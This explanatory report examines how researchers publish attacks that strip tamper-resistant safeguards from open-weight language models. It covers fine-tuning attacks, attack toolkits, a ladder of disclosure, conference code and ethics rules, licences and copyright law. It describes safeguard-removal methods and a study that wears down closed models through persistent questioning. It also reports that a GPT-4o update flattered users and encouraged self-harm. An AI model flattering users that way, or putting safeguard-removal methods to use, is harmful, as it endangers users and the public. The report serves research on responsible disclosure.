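# Disclosure of attacks that break tamper-resistant safeguards on open-weight AI models

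## The safeguards, the attacks and the choice about publishing

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns an input, such as a question, into a useful output. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 language model this way in January 2025, and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released two gpt-oss models that August. Most such developers don't release their training data or code, so specialists say "open-weight" and reserve "open source" for fuller releases.

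The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, explains why people value open-weight models. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so smaller laboratories and firms could not study or adapt one unless its weights were released. Users can also run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending private data to a company. The report estimates that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

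Open weights also let people remove a model's safeguards. Some developers therefore train their models so that dangerous knowledge, or compliance with harmful requests, is hard to restore. Researchers test these protections, often break them, and then have to decide how much of the attack to publish. Publishing a working method lets other researchers check the result and build better protections, but it also gives the method to people who could not have devised it themselves.

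### Why nobody can recall or patch a released model

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own computers, so it can screen the requests users send, close an abuser's account or quickly replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models, which people were downloading from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

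The developer cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy, because the copy sends nothing back. The developer also cannot recall it. A hosting site can delete the download page, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else saved or uploaded again. The developer can publish a patched version, but nobody has to install it, and a person who wants the flaw will keep the old one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open weights as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and no government can reverse the spread.

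A developer therefore has most of its leverage before release. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, first let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite this as a good example of staged release, though Z.AI co-wrote the document.

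A developer can also ship the weights with a filter, a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs, but anyone who has the weights can run them without it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) describes such add-ons as still useful because they reduce accidental harm, stop unsophisticated users and give companies a ready-made component for their own products. To stop someone willing to remove the filter, the developer needs a protection built into the weights themselves, so that it is part of every copy.

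### Three safeguards inside the weights

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes refusal training as the industry's standard method. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further, either on harmful requests paired with refusals or by rewarding the kind of answer that human raters prefer. This changes how the model responds to requests, but most of what it learned earlier stays in the weights, where anyone who gets past the refusal can reach it.

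Unlearning is meant to remove the hazardous information itself. The developer picks a "forget set" of texts on a hazardous subject and a "retain set" that represents everything the model should still handle well. Further training worsens the model's performance on the forget set while keeping its performance on the retain set steady. One common technique pushes the model's internal representations of hazardous text, the numbers it computes while processing a passage, towards random noise.

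Researchers often measure how well an unlearning safeguard works with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge closely related to the dangerous material, because a model that lacks this knowledge is expected to lack the dangerous material too. Guessing scores 25 per cent. An unprotected model scored 70.5 per cent on the biosecurity questions in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). A good unlearning safeguard brings that score close to 25 per cent and barely changes scores in other subjects.

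Developers devised many of these protections for closed models, whose users never touch the weights. Tamper-resistant training tries to make a refusal or unlearning safeguard last when the user can retrain the model at will. The method of Tamirisa and colleagues, called TAR, first installs an ordinary safeguard and then rehearses attacks on it. The training program applies a simulated attack to the model, measures how much of the safeguard the attack has destroyed, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will destroy less. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

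λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here L_TR is large when the safeguard fails after an attack, E averages over the attacks in the rehearsal, and L_retain is large when the model loses its general ability. The two λ values set how much weight each term gets. The retain term is needed because the easiest way to defeat every attacker would be to overwrite the model with noise, which would make it useless. The rehearsal is the method's weak point. Casper and colleagues observe that developers using this approach have trained against only a narrow class of attacks, and a real attacker can use a different kind.

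Developers can also filter the training data, removing hazardous text before training begins so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute, with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering can make a model more than ten times as resistant to harmful retraining as defences added afterwards do. A filtered model can still use hazardous information from a textbook or scientific paper that the user supplies with the question.

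### What it means to break a safeguard

A tampering attack is a change to a model's weights or internal workings that removes a safeguard. The most common method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. Other attacks delete or edit parts of the network. After a successful attack, a model with refusal training complies with requests it used to refuse, and a model that went through unlearning again answers questions on the hazardous subject. The attacker doesn't need to break into a computer, because the developer has already released the weights.

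Whether an attack counts as a break depends on what the safeguard's makers claimed. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so makers can only hope to make the work onerous. Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance only against an attacker with limited computing power, reasoning that anyone who could spend a large fraction of the original training cost could train an unprotected model instead. Qi and colleagues compare such claims to the TL-15 rating for household safes, which certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is wrong only if someone can open the safe within that time using those tools. Qi and colleagues tested two published safeguards within the limits their makers had set and found that both could still fail.

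Tamper-resistant safeguards often fail. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that a small amount of further training could reverse the existing tamper-resistance techniques, and it judged technical protections for open-weight models immature. Casper and colleagues point out that even when a safeguard withstands thousands of steps of retraining, the attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

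An attack that breaks a safeguard mainly restores what the model could do before, so the danger depends on the abilities of the underlying model. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a protected model and a copy with its safeguards removed widens as models grow, so the same attack matters more with each larger release. Qi and colleagues found that scores on WMDP, a commonly used benchmark, are sometimes unrelated to whether a model has lost a category of weapons knowledge. Recovered scores are therefore weaker evidence of danger, and low scores weaker evidence of safety, than they seem.

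### Who could use a published attack

How much a publication adds to the danger depends on who can act on it. Attacker tiers group would-be misusers by skill and resources. Novices can run what others have made, such as a program or a prompt from a forum, but they cannot retrain a model. Skilled hobbyists can follow a research paper, write or adapt the code it calls for, and rent the hardware. Experts can devise an attack without a paper to follow. Tse and colleagues draw finer distinctions, rising from ordinary users to skilled developers, professional teams, and actors whose resources match those of a model developer.

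These tiers measure skill at altering models, which is only part of what a misuser needs. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* (Zhang, 2026) separates technical sophistication from prior knowledge of the relevant field, and also includes organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A trained biologist who is a novice with model weights could gain more from someone else's packaged attack than a gifted programmer with no knowledge of biology would.

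A model's size also affects the risk, because running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues conclude that at the frontier this risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. That barrier is weaker than it seems, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and upload the result, and ordinary users then need only download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

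### The ladder of disclosure

A researcher who has broken a safeguard can choose how much to release. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) list what AI researchers can share, from basic insights through detailed results and code to trained networks and easy-to-use tools, and argue that each kind of output helps a different group. Disclosure of attacks on safeguards can be divided in the same way, into five levels.

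| Rung | What the researcher releases | Tier it newly reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | None; experts may still find the flaw themselves |
| Finding | A statement, with evidence, that the safeguard fails | Experts who had not thought to try |
| Recipe | A description full enough for a skilled reader to repeat the attack | Skilled hobbyists |
| Attack code | Working software that carries out the attack | Weaker hobbyists and the abler novices |
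| Stripped model | A copy with its safeguards already removed | The remaining novices |

Staying silent about a broken safeguard gives attackers no new information, but companies that build on the model keep relying on a false claim of safety. Publishing the finding corrects that claim, but it also creates what Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, call an attention hazard, because capable people learn that an attack would be worth the effort.

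A published recipe lets a skilled hobbyist carry out an attack without having to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication has the largest effect on people who can apply a method but could not invent it, a group they call the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing attack code extends this group to less skilled people. Experts gain little from the code, since they could rebuild it from the paper, but a person who can only run a script gains a great deal. If the model is published with its safeguards already removed, people don't need to run the attack or pay for the computing. This is close to what Ovadya and Whittlestone call a product hazard, which attracts people with minimal skill or only a weak wish to do harm.

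The rungs are less distinct in practice than in a table. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a paper without code often prompts further work that makes the method easier to apply, so others may turn a recipe into software. A researcher can also release more later but cannot withdraw what is already public, just as a developer cannot take back released weights. Ovadya and Whittlestone add the choices of when to release each item and to whom, which the ladder leaves out.

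Computer security offers a precedent for these choices, but it fits badly. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually warn its maker and publish later. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this tends to favour defenders because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully fixes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it to users. A warned developer of an open-weight model can correct its claims and improve the next model, and a host can take down a download page, but neither can patch the copies already in circulation, so the published attack will keep working on them.

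Researchers have no settled custom to follow either. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, reviewed security research on language technology and found alarming gaps in its handling of harm minimisation and responsible disclosure. Some people in the field would publish the attack with its code, so that others can check that it works and test new safeguards against it. Others would publish the finding, with enough evidence to correct a false claim of safety, but withhold the method. Still others would first warn the developers and hosts of the affected models, then publish after an agreed time for them to respond.

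## What researchers who broke these safeguards have released

### A count of 80 security papers

Lent and colleagues surveyed how authors in a neighbouring field handle disclosure. They took 80 papers on the security of language technology from the ACL Anthology, an online archive of language technology research. They searched for "security" together with terms for three kinds of attack. An adversarial attack alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, a backdoor attack plants a hidden trigger in the model, and a data reconstruction attack recovers private text from the model or its internal numbers. They left "attack" and "defense" out of the search to avoid biasing the results, and kept the papers whose titles or abstracts clearly concerned security. Sixty of the papers date from 2019 to 2023 and twenty from 2024.

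They then checked each paper for discussion of harm. A paper with an ethics section counted. If there was none, they checked the conclusion, limitations and introduction, then searched the full text for the stem "ethic". They looked for coordinated disclosure in a similar way, with search words such as "disclose" and "contact". For code, they checked whether the paper's link still worked and led to any scripts.

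Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics, none reported coordinated disclosure, and 36 per cent came without usable code. Lent and colleagues consider both the lack of coordinated disclosure and the missing code failings by the norms of computer security. About 51 papers came with usable code, so at least a dozen of those must not have discussed ethics.

Researchers who considered harm disagreed about whether their work could cause any. About 37 per cent of the papers mentioned misuse. Papers on backdoor attacks did so most often, and those on adversarial attacks least often. Several researchers who proposed defences thought misuse of a defence unlikely or even impossible, but one team warned that an attacker could study its defence to get around it. That warning applies especially to tamper-resistant safeguards. The makers of both safeguards that Qi and colleagues broke had put the protected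 models online, where anyone could practise attacking them.

Lent and colleagues attribute the missing warnings partly to which models researchers attacked. Some were simple models the researchers had trained themselves, and others were older standard models such as Google's BERT, which was no longer state of the art. But BERT was still widely used and Google still distributed it, so researchers could have warned the company. Researchers who attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, also did not say whether they had warned anyone. As a better example from outside their sample, Lent and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues, who reported an attack on a closed model to OpenAI in 2024 and published only after the company had reduced the risk.

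The sample is a weak guide to research on tamper-resistant safeguards because none of the search terms refers to retraining a model or removing its safeguards, and the collection stops in 2024. Lent and colleagues also excluded preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, because nobody had vetted their claims. They acknowledge that researchers publish many attack methods as preprints. To check their coverage, they followed citations from 11 widely cited papers and estimated a total of about 2,782 works on the security of language technology. Their sample includes more than a third of the roughly 200 that appeared at the main conferences and journals of its own field, but only about one in forty of the total.

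The coding also records only what authors wrote down. A researcher who emailed a developer but did not mention it in the paper counts as having reported no disclosure. The count of missing code does not distinguish code withheld to prevent misuse from code whose link went dead.

### Five decisions about what to release

More directly relevant evidence comes from five papers. Four tested safeguards on open-weight models, and the fifth attacked closed models but divided its material in an unusual way.

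Qi and colleagues published their finding along with their code and a detailed account of their experiments. In a two-sentence ethics statement, they concede that the paper points out ways around the safeguards but say they expect a net benefit from better safety evaluations. They use a longer reproducibility statement to explain where readers can find the technical details and the software.

Qi and colleagues also contacted the makers of both safeguards before publishing, though they describe this as a check that they had rebuilt each method correctly. Members of both teams commented on the manuscript. Tamirisa's team had replaced its protected model after finding a flaw in the data used to train it, and asked Qi and colleagues to report results on the new version. The makers therefore learned of the problem early and had a chance to respond, which is much of the purpose of a warning. However,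 Qi and colleagues do not mention agreeing to a delay or contacting the sites that hosted the models.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, released software that removes a model's safeguards and compares its behaviour before and after. The removal methods come from earlier published work. The paper criticises Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, three large developers of open-weight models, for having published no evidence that they test how their models behave once safeguards are removed, and it offers the toolkit for that testing. The impact statement says the purpose is to raise awareness and encourage tamper-resistant safeguards. The main text does not mention warning any of the three companies.

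The FAR.AI team withheld the answers to a set of 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, which it built to measure how readily a model helps with serious crimes. It published only the questions, to avoid what it calls information hazards, meaning harm that comes from spreading true information. For the same reason, it scored the models' knowledge with a proxy, the harmless multiple-choice questions of WMDP. A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and the team judged that publishing them could be a security risk. It was less strict with the toolkit's training material, which includes harmful requests paired with answers that comply.

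Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) went further towards a finished product with *TamperBench*, software that bundles nine tampering attacks with seven published defences and a set of tests. One script runs the chosen attacks on whatever model the user supplies. The software also searches automatically for the version of each attack that does the most damage while leaving the model useful. Hossain and colleagues justify this by arguing that makers of safeguards each test against their own choice of attacks, so nobody can compare the results, and defences look stronger than they are. In the main text, they invite other researchers to contribute new attacks and defences but make no statement on ethics or disclosure.

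OpenAI made a different choice with its own model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how OpenAI staff attacked gpt-oss before its release. The staff trained one version to stop refusing requests, then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. In a short paragraph headed "Responsible disclosure", Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the procedure could inform attackers, but argue that the benefits of openness outweigh this risk because they share only high-level details. They say the altered weights will stay private, but give no separate reason.

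Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloaded the altered weights would get the result of such an effort for free, which is probably why the weights were not released. They would also carry more risk than a model with only its refusals removed, because the training tried to add dangerous abilities too. The gains were limited, though, and the altered model generally scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models.

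Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment without the withheld details. This matters because the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, and the company had an interest in the outcome. Wallace and colleagues ran some of the tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, but readers still have to trust that OpenAI's staff attacked their own model as hard as they could.

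The fifth paper, *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), tests whether persistent questioning wears down three closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its attacks are made through conversation and leave the models' weights untouched. Owiredu-Ashley describes the successful approaches in general terms but withholds the exact prompts, reasoning that they could help misusers more than they would benefit research. Researchers who want to replicate the work can request the full material from the author. The public version also omits descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks, but verified safety researchers can request summaries.

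Of these authors, only Owiredu-Ashley explains a decision not to warn anyone. Other researchers had already documented the forms of persuasion that worked on the models, so Owiredu-Ashley saw no new technical flaw to report.

The paper's release of an attacker model seems inconsistent with its care over prompts. Ordinary models often refused to write attacks, so Owiredu-Ashley retrained an open-weight model to write them, and lists it among the published items. A person who obtained this model would not have the prompts that worked in the experiment, but could use it to produce new ones. Owiredu-Ashley reports that the model is unreliable, as it sometimes still refuses and drifts off its task in long conversations.

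| Paper | Year | Rungs released | Held back | Whom the authors warned | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 2024 | Finding, recipe, attack code | No statement | No warning reported, but they consulted the makers of both safeguards | Better safety evaluations |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | 2025 | Finding, recipe, attack code | Answers to questions on weapons and cyberattacks | No statement | The toolkit should encourage stronger safeguards, while the answers are an information hazard |
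| Wallace and colleagues | 2025 | Finding, recipe in outline only | Altered weights | Nobody to warn, since the developer tested its own model | Openness outweighs the small help that an outline gives attackers |
| Hossain and colleagues | 2026 | Finding, recipe, attack code | No statement | No statement | Researchers need a common way to compare safeguards |
| Owiredu-Ashley (closed models) | 2026 | Finding, attack code, attacker model | Exact prompts and two task descriptions, both open to requests | Nobody | Exact prompts would help misusers, and the weaknesses were already known |

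### Patterns in a small set

All three teams that tested other people's open-weight models published their attack code, and the code became easier to use with each paper. Qi and colleagues wrote software to produce the results in their own paper. Dombrowski and colleagues said that software did not look easy to extend, and built a general toolkit instead. Hossain and colleagues then covered more attacks and automated the search for the most effective settings. On the ladder, all of this is attack code, but a script that repeats one experiment mostly helps people who already understand it, while a maintained toolkit with instructions also helps people with less skill.

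None of the four papers on open-weight models offers a stripped model for download, though only Wallace and colleagues explicitly say they are keeping theirs private. Withholding the stripped model achieves less when the attack code is public, because anyone who can run the code and pay for the computing can make one. It then stops only novices, who, as Wallace and colleagues note, could already find stripped copies of many other models online.

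Apart from OpenAI's team, the researchers who withheld material on safety grounds withheld harmful content but published the means of getting it. Dombrowski and colleagues withheld the answers to dangerous questions but released software that makes a model willing to answer them. Owiredu-Ashley did much the same with prompts. Withholding the content keeps readers from copying dangerous passages from the paper's files, but it does little to stop someone willing to run the software. In Dombrowski's case, though, that person would get only what the model knows, which may be wrong or incomplete.

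No author reports an embargo or a warning to a model host. Owiredu-Ashley argues that the weakness was already public. Dombrowski's and Hossain's teams could have argued the same, since both relied largely on published attacks, but neither did. Readers can't tell whether those two teams considered a warning and rejected it, sent one privately, or never thought of it.

Five papers are too few to show how common any of these choices is, and they are not fully independent. Three of Hossain's co-authors work at FAR.AI, where the whole of Dombrowski's team is based, and *TamperBench* includes the earlier toolkit's questions among its tests. Withholding the software would have defeated much of the purpose of the four papers that published code, since three present a tool as their main contribution and the fourth, by Qi and colleagues, is about how to test safeguards properly. A team that had discovered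 a single new attack might choose not to publish its code. The earliest of the five papers dates from December 2024, so they are not evidence of what was released with the first papers to show that retraining could undo a model's refusals.

Any survey of publications, including the one by Lent and colleagues, also misses researchers who break a safeguard and tell nobody, or tell only the developer. The published papers may therefore make the field look more open than it is.

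## What conferences, licences and laws ask of authors

Researchers in this field publish mainly at peer-reviewed conferences. The main ones in machine learning are NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, and USENIX Security is a leading one in computer security. The organisers set their own rules on code and ethics and enforce them by rejecting papers or withdrawing acceptance. Those rules don't bind researchers who post a paper online without submitting it to a conference. A model's licence binds the people who download the model, and US copyright law restricts tools for bypassing technical protection.

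NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and USENIX all want results that other people can repeat, and they want authors to limit harm. These aims conflict when a paper breaks a safeguard. None of the four conferences makes public code an absolute condition of acceptance. The rules below come from the 2026 handbook of NeurIPS (2026), ICLR's guidelines for its 2027 meeting, ICML's 2026 instructions, and USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for its 2027 symposium.

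| Conference | Code | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Optional unless it is central to the contribution | Compulsory checklist and Code of Ethics |
| ICLR | Encouraged | Authors must acknowledge a Code of Ethics; a written statement is optional |
| ICML | Encouraged, and its availability counts in the decision | Authors should discuss risks where an application bears on human rights |
| USENIX Security | Expected, unless authors explain why they can't share it | A written appendix is recommended; reviewers can reject on ethical grounds |

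### What an author may withhold at NeurIPS

Every NeurIPS author must complete a checklist, answering each question yes, no or not applicable and giving a short justification. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes the questions and the conference's guidance alongside its own answers. Under that guidance, "[No] is an acceptable answer" to the question about code, and reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for not including code unless the code is its main contribution, as with a new benchmark. A team with one new attack could therefore keep its software private, but the makers of a toolkit like *TamperBench* probably could not.

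NeurIPS is stricter about the description of the method. Authors must say whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, and the guidance warns that reviewers will not take a "no" well. They must offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", which can be detailed instructions in place of code. An author can therefore withhold code but would find it hard to publish a result without explaining the method. For papers that introduce a new model, the guidance suggests that authors could instead give registered users access to a hosted copy. An author who had stripped a model's safeguards might argue for the same arrangement, so that other researchers could confirm the result without learning the method.

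Another question covers releases with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS tells authors to release them with controls, such as usage guidelines, restricted access or safety filters. It asks for a "best faith effort" because it recognises that effective controls are difficult to provide.

Yu and colleagues show how an author can satisfy both sets of questions. They trained one language model to write harmful requests and another to resist them. They released a cleaned-up archive of attacks and the training code for the resisting model, but kept the attacking model's weights private and offered the full archive only to people who agree not to misuse it. They still answered "yes" to the question on open code. Owiredu-Ashley, who published a comparable attacking model, would have had to describe some control on it or argue that it posed no high risk.

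The Code of Ethics also tells authors who expose a security vulnerability to "follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". That instruction is hard to apply to an open-weight model, because its developer may have no such procedure and other people also own systems that run it. It is also unclear how binding the instruction is, because NeurIPS presents that part of the Code as proposed measures, but the checklist asks authors whether their research conforms to the Code "in every respect".

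NeurIPS applies these rules lightly. It tells reviewers that a "no" answer on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harm. A reviewer who suspects a violation of the Code can refer the paper to an ethics committee, which comments on the paper but cannot reject it. The programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality, and NeurIPS can revoke a paper's published status.

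### ICLR and ICML

ICLR last reviewed its Code of Ethics in August 2020, years before developers released the models discussed here. The Code calls for methods that are "transparent and reproducible" and for research that minimises threats to health, safety and security, but it gives no guidance for an author who cannot do both. It also calls for full disclosure of a system's problems to "the appropriate parties", including anyone who may deploy the system, which for an open-weight model could mean almost anyone. ICLR describes the Code as a set of principles, not prescriptive rules, but reserves the right to reject work that violates it.

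Timing is the more practical difficulty at ICLR. For the 2027 meeting, authors had to submit papers by 16 September 2026, and reviews become public on 29 October. ICLR keeps papers withdrawn after the submission deadline on its public site, and it releases rejected papers too. An author who wants to give a developer time to respond therefore has to send the warning well before submitting. NeurIPS, by contrast, publishes a rejected paper only if its authors choose that.

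ICLR tells authors that code uploaded with a submission, or linked from it, will become public alongside the paper. To share code only with the reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them, authors must wait until the discussion opens and send them a private link.

ICML does not require authors to publish code, but it says that "easy availability of code will be taken into account" in its decisions, so a team that withholds an attack for safety may be at a disadvantage. ICML also asks for a thoughtful discussion of risks when a paper's application bears directly on human rights, and gives weapons as an example. A paper on restoring a model's weapons knowledge would plausibly qualify. Discussing the risks would satisfy this guidance even if the paper disclosed the attack in full.

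### USENIX Security's rule: share it or explain

For its 2026 symposium, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) required every paper to include an appendix listing the data, scripts and software needed to judge it. Authors had to make these artifacts available when they submitted the paper and explain any omission. USENIX warned in its call for artifacts that it would reject even conditionally accepted papers that withheld material without a satisfactory reason.

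One reason USENIX accepted in 2026 for withholding code was to stop attackers from using a method "before defenses are deployed". No defence can be deployed to copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so an author could claim that the condition will never be met and withhold the code for good. A reviewer could object that the exception was only meant to be temporary. USENIX removed this difficulty for 2027 by listing "adversarial risk" as a reason, with no time limit.

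For 2027 USENIX also asks authors to submit artifacts to the reviewers where possible, even those that will stay private. Only the committee members assigned to the paper may see them, and they must keep them confidential. Reviewers can then run an attack and confirm that it works without the code becoming public. Acceptance still depends on the release of every submitted artifact that can be made public, and the USENIX artifact committee checks that the links work. But when an artifact stays private, later researchers cannot repeat the reviewers' check and must trust a few anonymous people.

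USENIX's 2026 ethics rules were the most demanding among the four conferences. Authors had to identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, describe the possible harms and what they had done about them, and explain why they had decided to publish. USENIX told them that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish finished work, and that following an earlier paper's procedure was not enough justification. A team therefore could not defend releasing attack code merely by pointing to others who had done so.

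USENIX also expected researchers to report a vulnerability privately to the responsible party as soon as they found it, and to state in the paper whom they had told and what happened. It could reject a paper if the researchers had not done this and gave no convincing reason for the delay. A removable safeguard may not count as a vulnerability under this rule, since USENIX justified early warning by the need to start repairs. Researchers who had warned nobody would have had to argue in writing that it did not count.

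USENIX no longer requires an ethics appendix for 2027, but it strongly encourages one and refers authors to the 2026 guidelines. It expects little ethical analysis for established research approaches and more for new or substantial risks of harm. Retraining a model to remove its refusals is now an established approach, so some authors may conclude that they need to write very little, but reviewers can still ask for more or reject the paper.

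USENIX normally publishes papers from its first round of reviews soon after it receives the final versions, which for 2027 means after 14 January. Authors can also ask it to hold a paper until the symposium opens on 11 August, which gives a developer nearly seven extra months. The delay applies only to the conference's copy, so authors can still post a preprint.

### Licences that forbid removing safeguards

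Licence restrictions on this research vary by developer. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0. Both are standard permissive licences that let people alter the model and distribute the altered version, and neither bans removing safeguards.

Since Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models has forbidden users to intentionally circumvent or remove safety measures, or to help others do so. Google's prohibited use policy for Gemma 3 also bars attempts to bypass safety filters.

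On a plain reading of Meta's terms, a researcher who retrains a Llama model to test whether its refusals survive has already broken them, because the test consists of removing the safeguard. Publishing attack code goes further, since it helps other people remove the safeguard too. A paper that reports only that the safeguard failed is much harder to describe as facilitation, and a detailed recipe falls somewhere in between. Meta could end the researcher's licence, requiring them to stop using the model and delete it. It could also try to sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training program sets the numbers rather than a person.

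Conference rules can give a licence more force than the developer's own enforcement does. NeurIPS asks authors whether they have "properly respected" the licences of the models they used, and ICLR tells researchers in its Code to respect licence agreements. USENIX is more tolerant in its 2026 guidelines. It accepts that an experiment may violate terms of service if the authors have weighed the risks and judged it appropriate, and it lets them leave some or all of their reasoning out of the paper. USENIX wrote that passage with online services in mind, but the same reasoning could apply to a model licence. A researcher who tested Llama's safeguards could therefore find the work harder to justify at NeurIPS than at USENIX.

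### Whether copyright law reaches a safeguard in the weights

Section 1201, which Congress added to US copyright law in 1998, bans circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans offering the public tools designed mainly for that purpose, which is the greater threat to someone publishing attack code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for decrypting DVDs, even though the court accepted that computer code is a form of speech.

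This law probably does not cover a safeguard trained into open weights. The safeguard would have to control access to a copyrighted work, and anyone who has downloaded the model already has all of its weights. Refusal training changes what the model produces but does not restrict access to the weights. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), another appeals court similarly found that a printer's check on its toner cartridges did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who owned the printer could read that software directly from its memory.

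Copyright does not protect facts, so hazardous facts about biology or chemistry would not count as a protected work if a developer argued instead that the safeguard controls access to knowledge inside the model. The argument would be stronger for a safeguard that stops a model from reproducing a copyrighted book, but tamper-resistant safeguards are mostly built for other purposes. The question appears to be untested in court.

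In 2024, petitioners asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201's ban on circumvention to cover research into bias and other flaws in generative AI. The Office, which recommends temporary exemptions every three years, recommended against this one, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed the recommendation that October. The Office reasoned that an exemption would not help because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201. That reasoning concerned models that companies host, and it left open whether altering downloaded weights could ever count as circumvention.

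Even a successful petition would have done little to help researchers publish, because these exemptions can allow them to break a safeguard but not to distribute the software that does it. The next round of exemptions is due to finish in October 2027.

If a court applied section 1201 to safeguards in model weights, attack code could breach both the law and the rules of NeurIPS, which prohibits circulating research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". That risk is remote for now, and a licence such as Meta's is the more concrete legal constraint.

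### Promises not to sue

A developer could remove much of this risk by promising not to act against researchers who work in good faith, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. In March 2025, Longpre and Appel called for such promises in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which summarises a paper by 34 authors. They argue that broad terms of service, such as bans on "reverse engineering", deter people from looking for flaws. Under their proposal, a developer would publish rules for testers and commit not to take legal action without evidence that a tester had broken them. The paper supplies legal wording that developers can adopt.

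Longpre and Appel do not name any developer that had adopted the proposal. The paper's authors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but an employee's co-authorship does not commit the employer. Meta, whose licence makes the promise most useful to people testing open-weight safeguards, is not among the 24, nor are Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some developers already pay for reports of flaws, but Longpre and Appel note that these schemes often cover only security flaws. They might not cover a safeguard that fails under retraining.

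The proposal also fits closed models better than open ones. A safe harbour could address researchers' fear that a company will close their accounts for testing its hosted model. Someone with a downloaded copy has no account to lose and needs protection mainly from claims under the licence. For a safe harbour to be useful for this research, the company would have to state whether it covers publishing attack code or only carrying out the test. Longpre and Appel write about protecting people who investigate and report flaws, with public disclosure after a delay, which leaves it unclear whether releasing attack software would be protected.

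## The case for publishing the attack with its code

Many researchers publish attack code despite the legal uncertainty, because they think security improves when anyone can run the attacks that break a system. They took this view from cryptography and computer security, where it has a long history.

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key, which its users could change. Cryptographers came to treat open attack as the normal test of a cipher. When the US standards institute, NIST, wanted a new encryption standard in 1997, it invited submissions from anyone, published the candidates and asked outside cryptographers to attack them. The winner became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which now protects much of the world's data.

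In the early 1990s many software companies ignored private reports of flaws, so some researchers began posting full details, often with working code, to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. The publicity pushed companies to write patches, but it also helped attackers before the patches were ready. Most researchers later settled on warning the maker first and publishing after a delay. When they publish, many still include proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that the flaw is real.

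### How researchers broke thirteen published defences

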